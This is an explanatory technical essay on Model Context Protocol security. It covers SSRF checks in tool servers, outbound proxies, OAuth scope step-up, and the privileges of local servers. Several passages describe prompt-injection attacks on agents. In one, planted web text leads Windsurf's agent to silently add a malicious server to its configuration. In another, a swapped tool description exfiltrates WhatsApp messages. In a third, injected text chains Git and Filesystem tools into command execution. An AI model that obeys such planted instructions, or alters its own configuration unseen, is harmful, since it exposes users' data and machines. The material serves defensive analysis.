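A sound check protects only the tools that use it. The jshook server, which gives agents tools for JavaScript analysis and security research, had a central policy that blocked private and reserved addresses unless someone had explicitly authorised them. Its HTTP, TCP and TLS connection tools applied this policy. NVD's *CVE-2026-49856 Detail* (2026) describes two tools in version 0.3.1 that skipped it, looking up the target and contacting it directly. One was a probe, which tests whether a machine answers, and the other was a traceroute tool, which lists the machines on the route to a destination.

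A caller could use the tools to map the internal network even after the operator had forbidden local access. The leak was limited because the tools revealed which machines existed and how to reach them, but not what they contained. OSV's *CVE-2026-49856* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 4.3, and version 0.3.2 fixes it.

Flowise, a program for building AI agents, had a more serious version of the problem. After earlier SSRF flaws, its developers added a shared component that blocked forbidden addresses and pinned the result of each lookup. But several tools used ordinary HTTP libraries instead, so the earlier flaws remained open in those tools, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-35319 · Npm · Flowise+1* (2026). JPMorgan's server similarly had a check in one tool but not in a related one.

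All three projects had code to prevent this, but each new tool was safe only if its author remembered to use that code. Tymshare had the same problem, because its staff would have had to examine every place in the compiler that wrote a file. The check should therefore sit at a point that every outgoing connection must pass through. Inside a program, the developer can build the check into the one component that opens connections and have automatic tests reject any tool that imports a different one. Outside the program, the operator can enforce the check through the network, whatever the code does.

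### An outbound proxy

An outbound proxy is a separate program that makes connections for other programs. It is unrelated to the MCP proxy servers that sign users in. When the tool server requests a page through it, the proxy looks up the name, checks the address and opens the connection. Because the proxy both checks and connects, it can pin the address for every tool behind it, including a browser. The MCP guide mentions Smokescreen, an open-source proxy designed to prevent SSRF.

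The operator must also block all outbound traffic that doesn't go through the proxy. Otherwise, a tool that ignores the proxy settings will connect directly, just as the Flowise tools bypassed their shared component. Even a mandatory web proxy wouldn't have stopped jshook's two faulty tools, because probes and traceroutes don't use HTTP. A firewall that drops everything except connections to the proxy would have stopped them.

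Requests to the server's own machine never cross the network, so neither the proxy nor an external firewall can catch them. To address this, the operator can run the server in a container that shares no loopback address with other programs. For encrypted connections, the proxy can normally read only the destination's name, so it can allow or block a whole site but not a single page.

An outbound proxy is another program to run and keep available, which is reasonable for a company that hosts many tool servers but a lot to ask of someone running one server on a laptop. A developer who publishes a server can't know whether its users will have a proxy, so the server's code still needs its own checks.

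### Protection at the metadata service

If a forged request gets past every other check, the cloud metadata service may still refuse it. AWS's IMDSv2 blocks requests from a simple page-reading tool, and Google's and Microsoft's services require a special header that such a tool wouldn't send. On AWS, the operator has to switch off IMDSv1, the old version, because a machine that accepts both is no safer than before. Software written for IMDSv1 may then stop working.

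These measures fail if a tool lets its caller choose the type of request and the headers, as general tools for calling web services sometimes do. They also protect only the metadata service, so an internal database without a password remains as exposed as before. An operator can limit the damage further by giving the machine's role very few permissions, or by giving the machine no role if the tool server never uses the cloud account.

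### What the MCP rules require

In technical standards, MUST marks an absolute requirement, while SHOULD allows exceptions for a good reason. The SSRF section of the Model Context Protocol guide uses the two words as follows.

| Measure | Force |
|---|---|
| Consider the risk of SSRF and take appropriate measures | MUST, for clients that run on a server |
| Require HTTPS in production | SHOULD |
| Block private and reserved addresses | SHOULD |
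| Apply the same checks to redirects | SHOULD |
| Use an outbound proxy | Operators SHOULD consider it |
| Pin the result of a name lookup | Developers are told to consider it |

The one absolute requirement lets the developer decide which measures are appropriate. A client could omit any single measure in the table and still comply, so an outside tester would struggle to show that it broke the rule. Pinning has the weakest wording, although the guide lists DNS rebinding among the attacks.

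A company may run both its tool servers and its authorization server on private addresses, and a client that always blocked those addresses couldn't sign in, so the guide lets the choice of protections depend on the network. This justifies some of the flexibility, but not for redirects, because a client can check a redirect's destination against whatever policy it has chosen.

The rules also have gaps. The MUST doesn't cover desktop clients, though the recommendations for clients still apply to them. The larger gap is that no rule covers tools that fetch an address supplied in a call's arguments. Most of the flaws described so far occurred in such tools, including those in Google's Toolbox, MarkItDown, mcp-fetch-server and jshook.

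This fits the protocol's general approach, which Akamai found leaves developers to decide how a server interacts with the systems behind it. Tool developers can still borrow the measures written for clients. But a developer who looks up SSRF in the guide will find a section about OAuth and could reasonably conclude that it doesn't apply to a tool that summarises web pages.

Mohiuddin's Internet-Draft, under the name Syed, would fill the gap. It says servers MUST treat every argument in a tool call as untrusted, and it calls tools vulnerable if they don't check the resolved IP address. But the draft is not binding, even where it says MUST.

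### Least privilege for a network position

A tool server's place on the network gives it permissions that no one grants on a consent screen. In the earlier notation, the server holds (connect, r) for every machine r that the network lets it reach. A tool server for an accounting service may need only two of these permissions, one for the accounting service and one for the authorization server, but on an ordinary company network it may hold thousands.

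Under least privilege, the operator sets the firewall to refuse all outgoing connections except those the server needs. For a tool server that queries one database, allowing only that database's address works much better than blocking private addresses. The database is itself at a private address, so blocking them all would make the server useless, and allowing them all would let it reach every other machine on the private network.

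A forged request can then go only to a service the server already uses. It can still do harm there, as Tymshare's compiler could have overwritten the usage statistics even under a narrower license. If the accounting service has an administration page on the same machine, the firewall will let the server reach that page. The server therefore has to restrict which requests it sends, and the accounting service should require proper credentials for each one.

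A general web-fetching tool is especially hard to protect because it is meant to open addresses nobody listed in advance. *Safe Fetch MCP Server* combines several of the checks above, which is about as much as code alone can do. Tomo1912 (2026) proposed similar checks for the example fetch server that the MCP project publishes, including private-address blocking and a check on name lookups. The proposal also included settings to permit private addresses and to change how the server checks certificates, so a user could undo part of the protection in a configuration file.

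The operator can add further protection by running the tool on a separate machine with no route to the company's network, no cloud role and no other services. The tool can then reach little beyond what any member of the public can reach, so an attacker who found another notation that the address check missed would not reach anything useful. The separation has to be complete. For instance, if a partner company admits visitors by IP address, the tool must not share an address that the partner trusts.

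Under this arrangement, an assistant that also needs the company's internal wiki would lose access to it. The operator could add a second tool that can reach only the wiki and uses the employee's own token, so the web-fetching tool needs no access to the internal network. This takes more work than one tool that fetches everything, and it separates only network access. The model can still read a page with the web-fetching tool and act on it with the wiki tool. It may also put internal text into a public URL and ask the web-fetching tool to open it, which the private-address checks would not stop.

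## What does scope minimisation require, and does the protocol achieve it?

An employee's own token protects a company only if the token permits little. Scope minimisation applies least privilege to tokens: a client starts with few scopes and requests more when an operation needs them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) supports every step of this process but recommends most steps rather than requiring them, and two of its rules for clients can leave a token with more permissions than the work requires.

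The Model Context Protocol security guide describes an attacker who copies an access token from a log, a program's memory or traffic on the user's machine. If the server advertised every scope it offers and the client requested them all, the attacker can use every tool, even if the user only wanted a list of invoices. An audience check confines the attacker to one tool server but doesn't limit what the attacker can do there.

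Broad tokens also cause trouble when nobody steals them. Revoking one stops everything the assistant does through that server, which gives an operator a reason to hesitate before revoking it. If every call carries the same all-purpose scope, it is hard to tell from the log what the user wanted. The guide also warns that users may decline a consent screen that shows a very long list of scopes.

### The rule in four steps

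The November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol introduced requests for additional scopes during use, according to the protocol's changelog. The full rule has four steps.

1. The server's first refusal, a 401 error, names the few scopes that basic, low-risk work requires. The client requests only those.
2. When a later call needs more, the server refuses it with a 403 error that names the missing scopes.
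3. The client sends the user through the sign-in again, gets a token with more scopes and repeats the call. MCP calls this step-up authorization.
4. The server decides whether this user may perform this particular action, even when the token has the right scope.

The text on the Model Context Protocol's official site uses SHOULD both for naming the scopes in a refusal and for requesting only the necessary ones. The more limited absolute requirements are that a client must treat the scopes named in a refusal as those the current operation needs, and a server must recognise when a broad scope includes a narrower one. A server that demands every scope at first contact is therefore ignoring advice but not breaking an absolute rule.

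### An example with five scopes

Suppose the accounting tool server defines five scopes:

- `invoices:read` lets the holder read invoices.
- `invoices:write` lets the holder create and change them.
- `customers:read` covers customers' contact and bank details.
- `payments:send` lets the holder pay suppliers.
- `users:manage` lets the holder add and remove logins to the company's account.

The user asks for the unpaid invoices, and the client calls the server without a token. The server replies:

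```
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer scope="invoices:read"
```

A real reply would also contain the address of the server's metadata document. The user approves one permission, and the client gets its first token. Later the user asks the assistant to correct a wrong amount. The token doesn't allow changes, so the server replies:

```
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
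                         scope="invoices:write"
```

The client adds the new scope to the old one, opens the browser again and gets a second token. It does the same when the user asks the assistant to pay a supplier.

| The user asks the assistant to | Refusal | Scopes in the new token | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| List unpaid invoices | 401, naming `invoices:read` | `invoices:read` | Read the company's invoices |
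| Correct an invoice | 403, naming `invoices:write` | `invoices:read`, `invoices:write` | Also change the bank account that customers are told to pay |
| Pay a supplier | 403, naming `payments:send` | `invoices:read`, `invoices:write`, `payments:send` | Also send the company's money to an account of the thief's choice |

If a client requested all five scopes at the start, it would have a more powerful token than any of these before the user had seen an invoice. A thief could use it to send payments and read customers' bank details. The worst addition is `users:manage`, because the thief could create a login that keeps working after the company revokes the token.

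The authorization server fixes a token's scopes when it issues the token, so a thief who copied the first token can still only read invoices, even after the user has approved payments. If the thief tries to pay someone, the tool server returns a 403, and the thief would need the user to approve another sign-in.

Even the first token would be useful to an attacker. The user wanted the unpaid invoices, but the token gives access to every invoice the user is allowed to see, because these scopes divide access by type of operation, not by document.

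### What the server must check besides the scope

According to the guide, a common mistake is to treat the scopes in a token as sufficient without further checks on the server. A scope records what the user allowed the client to do, but doesn't establish that the user has the right to do it.

Suppose a clerk approves `payments:send` in the morning and loses the authority to make payments at noon. The token is still valid in the afternoon, so the tool server has to look up the clerk's current role. It may also have to check the amount against a limit and confirm that the supplier belongs to the clerk's company. With a shared service account, no other program can make these checks.

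### When the first refusal names no scope

If a 401 response doesn't include a scope, the rules direct the client to request every scope in `scopes_supported`, a field in the server's published metadata document. If that field is missing too, the client requests no particular scopes, and OAuth lets the authorization server apply a default or refuse the request.

In the example, if an author put all five scopes in that field and none in the 401, every client would get a five-scope token on first contact. No 403 would follow, so the user would never be asked separately about payments.

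The guide defends this fallback by arguing that MCP clients are general-purpose programs. A chat assistant can't determine whether an accounting server needs `customers:read` to list invoices. Requesting everything leaves the choice to the authorization server and the user, and avoids interrupting the user later. According to the guide, this still follows least privilege.

The point about the client's ignorance is sound, but the user may not know any better. The user sees the same scope names, perhaps with a short description, and wants to get on with the task. An authorization server may issue fewer scopes than the client requested, and tool servers should accept the resulting token. But users can remove scopes only if the consent page lets them.

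The server's author therefore determines whether the fallback is minimal. `scopes_supported` is meant to hold only the scopes needed for basic use, though its name suggests a full catalogue, and the guide lists publishing every scope there as a common mistake. An author loses nothing by keeping the list short, because the server may name unlisted scopes when it refuses a later request. Naming the scopes in the first 401 response is safer still, because the client then uses those instead of the list.

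### The loop WunderGraph met

WunderGraph makes Cosmo, an open-source platform for GraphQL, a query language that programs use to request data. Cosmo includes an MCP server that turns selected queries into tools. The company gave each tool its own scopes, so an agent could look up employees with `employees:read` but needed `employees:write` to change their records. Soormally's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* reports the results of testing this setup with the example client from MCP's official TypeScript library.

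The client connected with the `employees:read` scope and looked up the employees. When it tried to change a record, the browser kept opening for a new sign-in.

1. The client called the tool that changes records, using a token with only `employees:read`.
2. The server refused and named `employees:write`.
3. The library replaced the old scope with the new one and requested `employees:write` alone.
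4. The new token could change records but no longer read them.
5. The next request that needed `employees:read` failed. The library requested that scope alone and lost `employees:write`.
6. The client was back at step 1.

The bug was a single assignment where the library should have merged two sets of permissions. The rules already recommended a retry limit, which would have ended the loop but would not have given the agent both permissions at once.

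The library's developers had some excuse, because the Model Context Protocol rules of 2025-11-25 were unclear. They advised servers refusing a request over a missing scope to list the scopes the client already had as well, so the client could safely replace its old scopes with that list. The security guide, however, advised servers to name only what was missing. WunderGraph followed the security guide, but the library treated its list as complete. The text on step-up authorization didn't specify whether clients should add the listed scopes to their old ones or replace them.

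Soormally proposed that the server name only the scopes the operation needs and that the client add them to those it already has. The specification would explain that the named scopes are necessary for the operation but are not the complete list to request. He argued that the older arrangement conflicted with RFC 6750, the standard for using access tokens, under which a refusal names the scopes necessary for the requested resource. He also objected that the older arrangement would require the server to keep track of what each client holds. That objection is weaker, because the token arrives with the call and the server can often read its scopes. WunderGraph's own workaround for older clients reads the token's existing scopes and adds them to the refusal.

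The 2026-07-28 revision made all three changes. When announcing the release candidate, Model Context Protocol (2026) described the result as a clarification of how scopes accumulate. A developer could easily miss it because the revision's list of key changes doesn't include it.

### Tokens that only grow

The new rule can be written in one line. Let S₀ be the set of scopes the client first requests, and let Cₜ be the set named in the server's t-th refusal after that. The client then requests

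Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ ∪ Cₜ.

A union never removes anything, so the set of scopes can grow but not shrink. In the accounting example, S₂ contains three scopes. If the user then asks for the unpaid invoices again, the assistant needs only `invoices:read` but sends a token that can also make payments. Over a long connection, the token accumulates every scope the user has needed. Its only advantage over a token with all five scopes is that it leaves out `customers:read` and `users:manage`, which this user never needed.

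The guide defends having the client accumulate scopes because the server then doesn't have to remember each client's scopes, and the client doesn't lose permissions it will need again. Tabata adds that an agent's task may run for a long time across several systems and need more permissions along the way. Dropping the old scopes at every step would interrupt such a task repeatedly, as WunderGraph's test showed.

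Both points are reasons for the client to keep a scope until the task is finished, but not afterwards. The step-up procedure adds scopes, and the protocol has no matching procedure for removing them. Because the union of scopes is only a recommendation, a careful client could hold several tokens and send the narrowest one that works, but that is more work for its developer. Setting permissions for each task would address the problem more directly.

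The client merges the new scopes with those it previously *requested*, which may include some the user refused. If a client follows this wording literally, a user who declined `payments:send` yesterday would see it again on today's consent screen for an unrelated permission. The guide recommends that clients remember recent refusals to avoid repeating the same requests in a loop, which should help if a client also checks the merged list against those refusals.

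### Frequent prompts and approval by habit

Each step-up interrupts the user with another consent screen, so a server should list all the scopes an operation needs in one response. If it reports missing scopes one at a time, the user faces a consent screen for each.

The guide lets servers name more scopes in a refusal than the operation needs. Its minimum approach names only the required scopes, while its extended approach adds scopes the server expects the client to need soon. The guide recommends a middle approach, which adds scopes that are commonly used together. For example, adding `invoices:write` to a request for `payments:send` may be sensible if paying an invoice also marks it as paid. But the guide also warns against bundling unrelated privileges to avoid future prompts, and a server's author could easily do that under the extended approach.

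In *OAuth 2.0 Scope Aggregation for Multi-Step AI Agent Workflows*, an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Jia and Peng (2026) propose another way to reduce the prompts. They argue that repeated challenges tire users and delay the work. MCP has no standard way for a server to list the scopes each tool needs, so they would add an optional field to the tool's description. The agent would plan its task, combine the required scopes without duplicates, and ask the user once for each authorization server.

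Jia and Peng acknowledge two risks. The agent holds every step's permissions for the whole task, and users may approve a long list of permissions without understanding it. They recommend that the agent exchange its token for a narrower one after each step and revoke the last one when the task ends, and that the consent page group permissions by step. Exchanging tokens would remove permissions the agent no longer needs, which MCP's own procedure doesn't do. The method works best when the agent knows its steps in advance. An agent that chooses its next step from what it has just read will still have requests refused.

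The available measurements of user behaviour come from a related kind of prompt. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks users for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users accept 97% of these prompts. That figure alone proves little, since most of the commands are probably harmless, as Anthropic acknowledges.

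A test of dangerous commands is more informative. Hyrax reports from Anthropic's data that human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and did not get worse during the session. Anthropic used the results to justify replacing manual approval with that classifier, so it had an interest in the comparison. Still, the decline among the human testers is consistent with habituation.

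OAuth consent screens may fare better, because they appear less often, open in a browser and name a lasting permission instead of one command. But users also learn less from a scope such as `invoices:write` than from a specific command, which may make the screens less effective. Hyrax also reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them, and infers that people read plans but click through single prompts. That inference would support asking fewer, larger questions, as Jia and Peng propose. But users may reject a plan because it is a poor way to do the job, so the rejection rate doesn't show that they would notice an excessive permission.

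The guide says a lack of metrics lets developers come to see broad requests as normal. It recommends that servers log each request for more scopes and the scopes granted, which would show how often clients get less than they requested. To find out how often clients hold a scope they never use, an operator would also have to log tool calls.

### Clients that can't step up

Step-up authorization works only if the client responds to the 403 correctly, and several reports from 2026 suggest that some clients did not. A user of the coding program Cursor wrote in *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026) that the program offered no way to approve a missing scope during a session, so the user had to log out completely and consent again. *Mixed Auth & Scope Escalation Dissonance with MCP Spec*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, points out that OpenAI's instructions for developers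 differ from MCP's on how a server should request more scopes.

Server developers also had to do much of the work themselves. In March 2026, *feat(server): OAuth scope challenge support (step-up auth)* (SamMorrowDrums, 2026) proposed code for the official TypeScript library that would let developers declare the scopes for each tool. The library would then check the token for those scopes before the tool runs and send the correct refusal if the token lacks them.

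These are individual reports, and the companies may have fixed the problems since. But while such gaps exist, a server's developer has a strong reason to request every scope at the first sign-in, because users complain as soon as a tool fails halfway through a task, while a broad token causes no visible trouble until someone steals it.

### Servers and services outside the scheme

Scopes can't limit a client that has no OAuth token. MCP's authorization rules are optional and don't cover servers on stdio. About 70% of the live remote servers that Zhou and colleagues found used a fixed key or token, or no authentication. A fixed key may have its own limited permissions, but the user can't add to them through a consent screen when needed.

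The service behind the tool server may not offer narrow scopes either. Suppose the accounting service has only one scope, which covers everything. The tool server can still give its clients the five scopes from the example and enforce them itself, so a thief with a client's token is still limited to that token's scopes. But the tool server's own token for the accounting service allows everything, so anyone who breaks into the tool server, or finds a tool that skips the scope check, gets full access.

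Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* points out that all six authorization changes in the July revision, including the union rule, secure the exchange between one client and one authorization server. Tigera sells network security for this kind of deployment, but the observation is accurate. The tool server's access to the service behind it lies outside that exchange.

### Permission without a person present

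A server also can't tell from a scope whether anyone is watching the agent. WorkOS (2026), which sells sign-in software, gives the example of an agent that calls a tool to delete a production database three hours after the user granted the necessary scope. The server can't find out whether the user is still at the desk, but it allows the call because the token is valid and the scope is sufficient.

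The server needs a recent confirmation that the user is there. Step-up authorization can't provide this, because the token already has the required permissions. If the server returned a 403 anyway, the client would request more permissions instead of confirming that the user is there.

The OAuth standard RFC 9470 lets a server refuse a call because the user's last sign-in is too old or too weak, and state how recent or strong the next one must be. MCP's authorization rules don't include it. WorkOS considers this a deliberate limit on the protocol's scope, but argues that the gap matters more for agents, which may run unattended for days on one sign-in.

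Until MCP adopts the standard, WorkOS recommends that the server pause a dangerous call and send the user to an approval page. The approval should apply to one user and one operation with its exact arguments, require a fresh sign-in, and work only once. Tying it to the arguments prevents an agent from getting approval for a harmless deletion and using it for a different one. It also lets the user approve a particular action, which scopes don't. MCP already lets a server send the user to a web page during a call, and requires the server to confirm that the person who opens the page is the user who started the call. Otherwise, an attacker could start the call and trick someone else into approving it.

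### The NSA's criticism

In its May 2026 information sheet *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, the US National Security Agency (NSA) criticises the protocol's security as uneven and dependent on each developer's discipline. It objects that MCP lets developers decide whether to tie a session to an identity at all. Many servers have no authentication, and those that have it often fail to distinguish between permission to create, read, update and delete. MCP also gives the client and server no way to exchange the permissions attached to a user's role when they connect.

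The NSA finds that a server the user has already approved can often change what it does, or what data it uses, without asking again. In one demonstration, a malicious server showed a harmless tool description at installation and later replaced it with instructions that led the client to expose the user's WhatsApp messages. Scope minimisation would not necessarily catch such a change, because the new behaviour may need no new scope. The NSA sheet also describes how the GitHub server's blanket access let tools copy private material into public repositories.

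Parts of the NSA's criticism need correcting or updating. The NSA states that the core specification sets no requirements for tokens after they are issued. But the November 2025 revision, which its sheet cites, requires authorization servers to replace refresh tokens when they are used by clients that can't store a secret securely, and tool servers to reject expired tokens. That revision only recommends short-lived access tokens, so the NSA is right that developers have a lot of freedom. The July 2026 revision removed protocol-level sessions. A server that uses authorization now receives a token with every request and doesn't have to connect a session to a user. But authorization is still optional, so the NSA's main objection stands.

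Its recommendations rely more on separating and watching systems than on choosing scopes:

- **Boundaries.** Group tools by the sensitivity of their data, so that a weather tool and a tool for health records don't share an environment. Send outgoing connections through a filtering proxy that permits specific addresses.
- **Arguments and results.** Check every argument against a defined format and its intended context. Treat each tool's output as untrusted input to the next.
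- **Confinement.** Run tools in a sandbox and deny each server any files or networks it doesn't need.
- **Messages.** Sign sensitive messages and give them an expiry time, so that an attacker can't alter or replay them.
- **Records.** Log every tool call with its exact parameters and the identities involved, and feed the logs into the organisation's existing monitoring.
- **Upkeep.** Prefer maintained projects, keep an inventory of servers and their versions, patch known flaws, and scan the network for servers that nobody approved.

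The logs would complement scope minimisation. The MCP guide's logs would show which scopes a client obtained, and the NSA's would show what the agent then did with them. With both, an investigator could see that a client obtained `payments:send` at ten o'clock and which payments followed. The logs must leave out the tokens themselves, since a thief could take them from leaked logs.

The NSA also advises organisations to prefer a local server when they process private data, because the data is less likely to leak to an outside operator. This partly conflicts with scope minimisation, because a local server on stdio has no scope challenges and can usually open any of its user's files.

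## What does least privilege require of a server on the user's own machine?

A local server has all of its user's permissions on the computer unless someone has confined it. The AI application starts the server with a command from a configuration file, and the server can then read the user's documents and private keys, delete files, start other programs and connect to any machine the computer can reach.

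Token scopes don't limit a local server's access to the user's machine, because under the Model Context Protocol authorization rules a server on stdio SHOULD NOT follow the OAuth specification. Suppose a local accounting server gets a key that only permits reading invoices. The accounting service will reject any payment the server attempts with that key. But the operating system doesn't check the key when the server opens a file, so the server can read the user's tax returns whatever the key permits.

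The server may also be able to read credentials that belong to other servers. A configuration file can contain several servers' keys in plain text, and any unconfined server can read it. According to Expert Insights' *Disputed Research Suggests Claude Code CLI Leaks Credentials On macOS*, the security company Silverfort found that Claude Code on macOS kept its sign-in tokens, including those for connected MCP servers, in the system's password store without access controls, so any process could get them with one command. Silverfort called this a design flaw rather than a vulnerability, because an attacker must already be running code as the user. Anthropic closed the report as informative. An unconfined local server already runs as the user, so it could take the tokens for every connected remote server, even if the user had approved only narrow scopes for each one.

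The Model Context Protocol's maintainers consider it normal for a client and a stdio server to have equal privileges. Their security policy states that the official libraries don't protect either one from the other. A malicious server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run", and anyone who wants a server to have fewer rights must enforce that outside the library.

In the earlier notation, Priv(D) for a local server contains everything the user can do on the machine. Least privilege would limit it to accessing perhaps one folder and one online service.

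### Approval and confinement

Some AI applications let a user install a local server by clicking a link that contains the start-up command. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, July 2025) pointed out that an application could run such a command without showing it to anyone, and proposed a mandatory consent dialog. The maintainers adopted the proposal, and the Model Context Protocol security guide now requires the dialog but has weaker rules about what the server can do once it is running.

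| Measure | Force |
|---|---|
| Show the exact command with all its arguments, without shortening it | MUST, for one-click installation |
| Warn that the command runs code on the user's system and may be dangerous | MUST, for one-click installation |
| Wait for explicit approval, and let the user cancel | MUST, for one-click installation |
| Highlight dangerous commands and access to sensitive locations | SHOULD |
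| Run the server in a sandbox with minimal default privileges | SHOULD |
| Restrict its access to files, the network and other system resources | SHOULD |
| Let the user explicitly grant more, such as one folder | SHOULD |

Approval only determines whether the code runs, so confinement is needed to limit what it can reach. A user who approves the accounting server without a sandbox in effect gives it the whole home folder. With a sandbox, the same approval might give it only the user's invoice folder.

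The absolute requirements all concern approval, which gives the weaker protection of the two. A start-up command often names a package to download and run. The user can see the package's name in the dialog but not its code, and if the command doesn't fix a version, the code may later change. Delimarsky, the proposal's author, acknowledges that users may approve malicious commands despite the warning, and that a skilled attacker can make one look legitimate. On den.dev, he calls the dialog in Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, a necessary first step. The human testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped fewer than one in seven dangerous commands, which suggests that a dialog alone can achieve little.

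There are practical reasons to recommend confinement rather than require it. Operating systems offer different sandboxing tools, and some local servers legitimately need wide access, such as one that searches all the user's documents. But a client can follow every absolute rule in the table and still run each approved server with all the user's rights.

### A malicious start-up command

An attacker who controls the start-up command doesn't need a working tool server. The client runs the command to start the server, so the command has already executed by the time the client detects that no server has answered.

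The attacker might put the command in an installation link or in the settings of a shared software project. Check Point Research, a security company's research arm, tested the second method on Claude Code with "hooks", which are commands that run automatically at certain points in a session. The researchers added a hook that opened the computer's calculator to a project's settings file, then opened the project. The opening dialog mentioned running files "with your permission" but didn't warn that hooks would run without further confirmation. The calculator opened at once, and an attacker could have used a harmful command instead.

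A dialog does not protect against a command that runs before the user answers, or against one the dialog doesn't mention. Penligent, a security vendor, makes a similar point about settings that a program applies before determining whether the user trusts the project.

An attacker can also get the agent to write the command. In the coding program Windsurf, the agent could edit the file that lists the user's MCP servers. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes a four-step attack.

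1. The user visits the attacker's website and copies a prompt that looks harmless.
2. Windsurf requests the same site, which sends it a different page containing hidden instructions.
3. The agent follows them and adds a new server to the configuration file, without showing the user the change.
4. Windsurf starts the new "server", which runs the attacker's command.

The user doesn't click an installation link, so a dialog attached only to such links would never appear. The client needs to ask the user whenever a new command enters its configuration from any source. It could also put the configuration file outside the folders the agent may write to. If Windsurf had started new servers in a sandbox, the command would still have run, but without access to the user's keys.

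### A malicious or faulty server

Showing the user the command doesn't help much when the danger is inside the package. To test how easily an attacker could distribute a malicious package, OX Security submitted a trial entry to 11 MCP registries, which are public directories of servers. Nine accepted it, according to the company's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*. A user who found such an entry would see an ordinary command for installing an ordinary-looking tool.

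A flaw can make even a non-malicious server dangerous. In January 2026, the security company Cyata disclosed three flaws in the official MCP server for Git, a program that records successive versions of source code.

- **CVE-2025-68145.** The user could restrict the server to one repository, the folder in which Git keeps a project and its history. The server didn't check that later calls stayed inside it.
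- **CVE-2025-68143.** The tool for creating a repository accepted any folder on the machine.
- **CVE-2025-68144.** Two tools passed their arguments to Git unchecked, so a crafted argument could overwrite a file.

Text planted in a project's documentation could lead the user's own agent to make the calls, so the attacker didn't need to connect to the server. The server would then use the user's file permissions on the attacker's behalf. The first flaw is especially relevant to least privilege because the server ignored a limit the user had set. If the operating system had restricted the process to one folder, it would have enforced that limit despite the faulty code.

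Cyata also combined the Git server with the official Filesystem server, which lets an agent read and write files in permitted folders.

1. The planted text leads the agent to create a repository in a folder that the Filesystem server may write to.
2. The agent uses the Filesystem server to change the new repository's settings, so that Git will run a particular command whenever it processes a file.
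3. The agent asks the Git server to add a file, and Git runs the command.

The Filesystem server stayed inside its permitted folder and didn't run anything. The user had given one server the right to write files and another the right to operate Git, and together these rights let an attacker run any command. Reviewing each server separately would probably have missed this, since a file server is supposed to write files. The maintainers removed the repository-creating tool in version 2025.9.25 and fixed the other two flaws in version 2025.12.18.

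If the Git server had run in its own sandbox, the attacker's command could have reached only that sandbox's folders and network destinations. But the changed settings would have stayed on disk, and a sandbox can't control what other programs do with the files its processes leave behind. A developer who later used Git in that folder from an ordinary terminal would have run the command with full rights.

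### A web page that reaches a localhost server

Some local servers use HTTP instead of stdio and listen on a `localhost` port. Other computers can't normally connect to that port, but the user's browser can, and it runs code from every site the user visits. Browsers usually stop a page from reading another site's replies but often still let it send the request, which is all an attacker needs if the request runs a command. DNS rebinding can also let the attacker's page read the reply, by making the local server look like part of the attacker's own site.

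MCP Inspector, the project's official tool for testing servers, was open to an attack of this kind. It consists of a page in the developer's browser and a small local proxy, which starts servers through stdio when the page asks it to. Before version 0.14.1, the proxy didn't require any authentication. The flaw, CVE-2025-49596, scored 9.4 out of 10. The security company Oligo showed how a website could exploit it.

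1. A developer leaves Inspector running and visits the attacker's website.
2. Code on the website sends a request to the proxy's port on the developer's machine. The request names a command to start as a server.
3. The proxy can't tell this request from one sent by its own page, and runs the command with the developer's rights.

This is a confused deputy in Hardy's sense. The website can't start programs on the developer's machine itself, but it can make the proxy start a program of its choice. The maintainers fixed the flaw by making the proxy require a secret session token and check which site a request comes from.

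The research program GPT Researcher had a similar flaw, CVE-2025-65720. According to OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory*, an attacker-controlled page could make a local copy of the program run a command that gave the attacker remote control of the machine.

The simplest defence is to use stdio, since a web page can't write to another process's standard input. The Model Context Protocol guide recommends stdio for local servers. If a developer chooses HTTP, it recommends requiring a token or using a Unix domain socket, a local connection point to which the operating system can restrict access. The protocol's transport rules also require HTTP servers to check the `Origin` header, which the browser sets to the site that sent the request.

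A token doesn't protect a proxy like Inspector's if an attacker can run code inside the proxy's page. During sign-in, the tool server supplies the address that the client opens in the browser. A malicious server can supply JavaScript in the form of an address, and a client that doesn't check the address will run it. The script can then take the proxy's token from the page and use it to make the proxy start any command. Clients must accept only `http` and `https` addresses, and must not open them through a command shell, which could treat part of the address as another command. The guide also advises developers to sandbox both the proxy and the processes it starts, in case a script still gets through.

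### The dispute over stdio

In a report published on 15 April 2026, OX Security called command execution through stdio a critical, systemic flaw in MCP. The official libraries include a function that starts a local server from a given command and arguments. If a developer lets an outsider set those values, the outsider can run any command. The function returns an error if the command doesn't start a server, but only after running it.

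OX Security noticed the behaviour in GPT Researcher and then traced it to the official libraries. The company made more than 30 disclosures, obtained at least ten CVE numbers, and ran commands on six live commercial platforms.

| Program | How the attacker supplied the command | Whose machine ran it |
|---|---|---|
| LangFlow, IBM's program for building AI workflows | Through its settings, using a session token that it gave to anyone | The operator's |
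| Letta, a platform for AI agents | By changing a request to select stdio, which the settings page didn't offer | Letta's own |
| Flowise | Through the arguments of a permitted command | The operator's |
| Windsurf | Through planted text that made the agent edit its configuration | The user's |

Anthropic told OX Security that the behaviour was expected. Its reason was that an attack "requires explicit user permission for the file change" (ITPro, *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*). According to OX Security, Anthropic also considers the design a secure default and holds developers responsible for checking input (Infosecurity Magazine, *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads*). LangChain and Microsoft took a similar position. The vendors want the protocol to stay flexible and expect users to decide which projects they trust (bdtechtalks,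 *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*).

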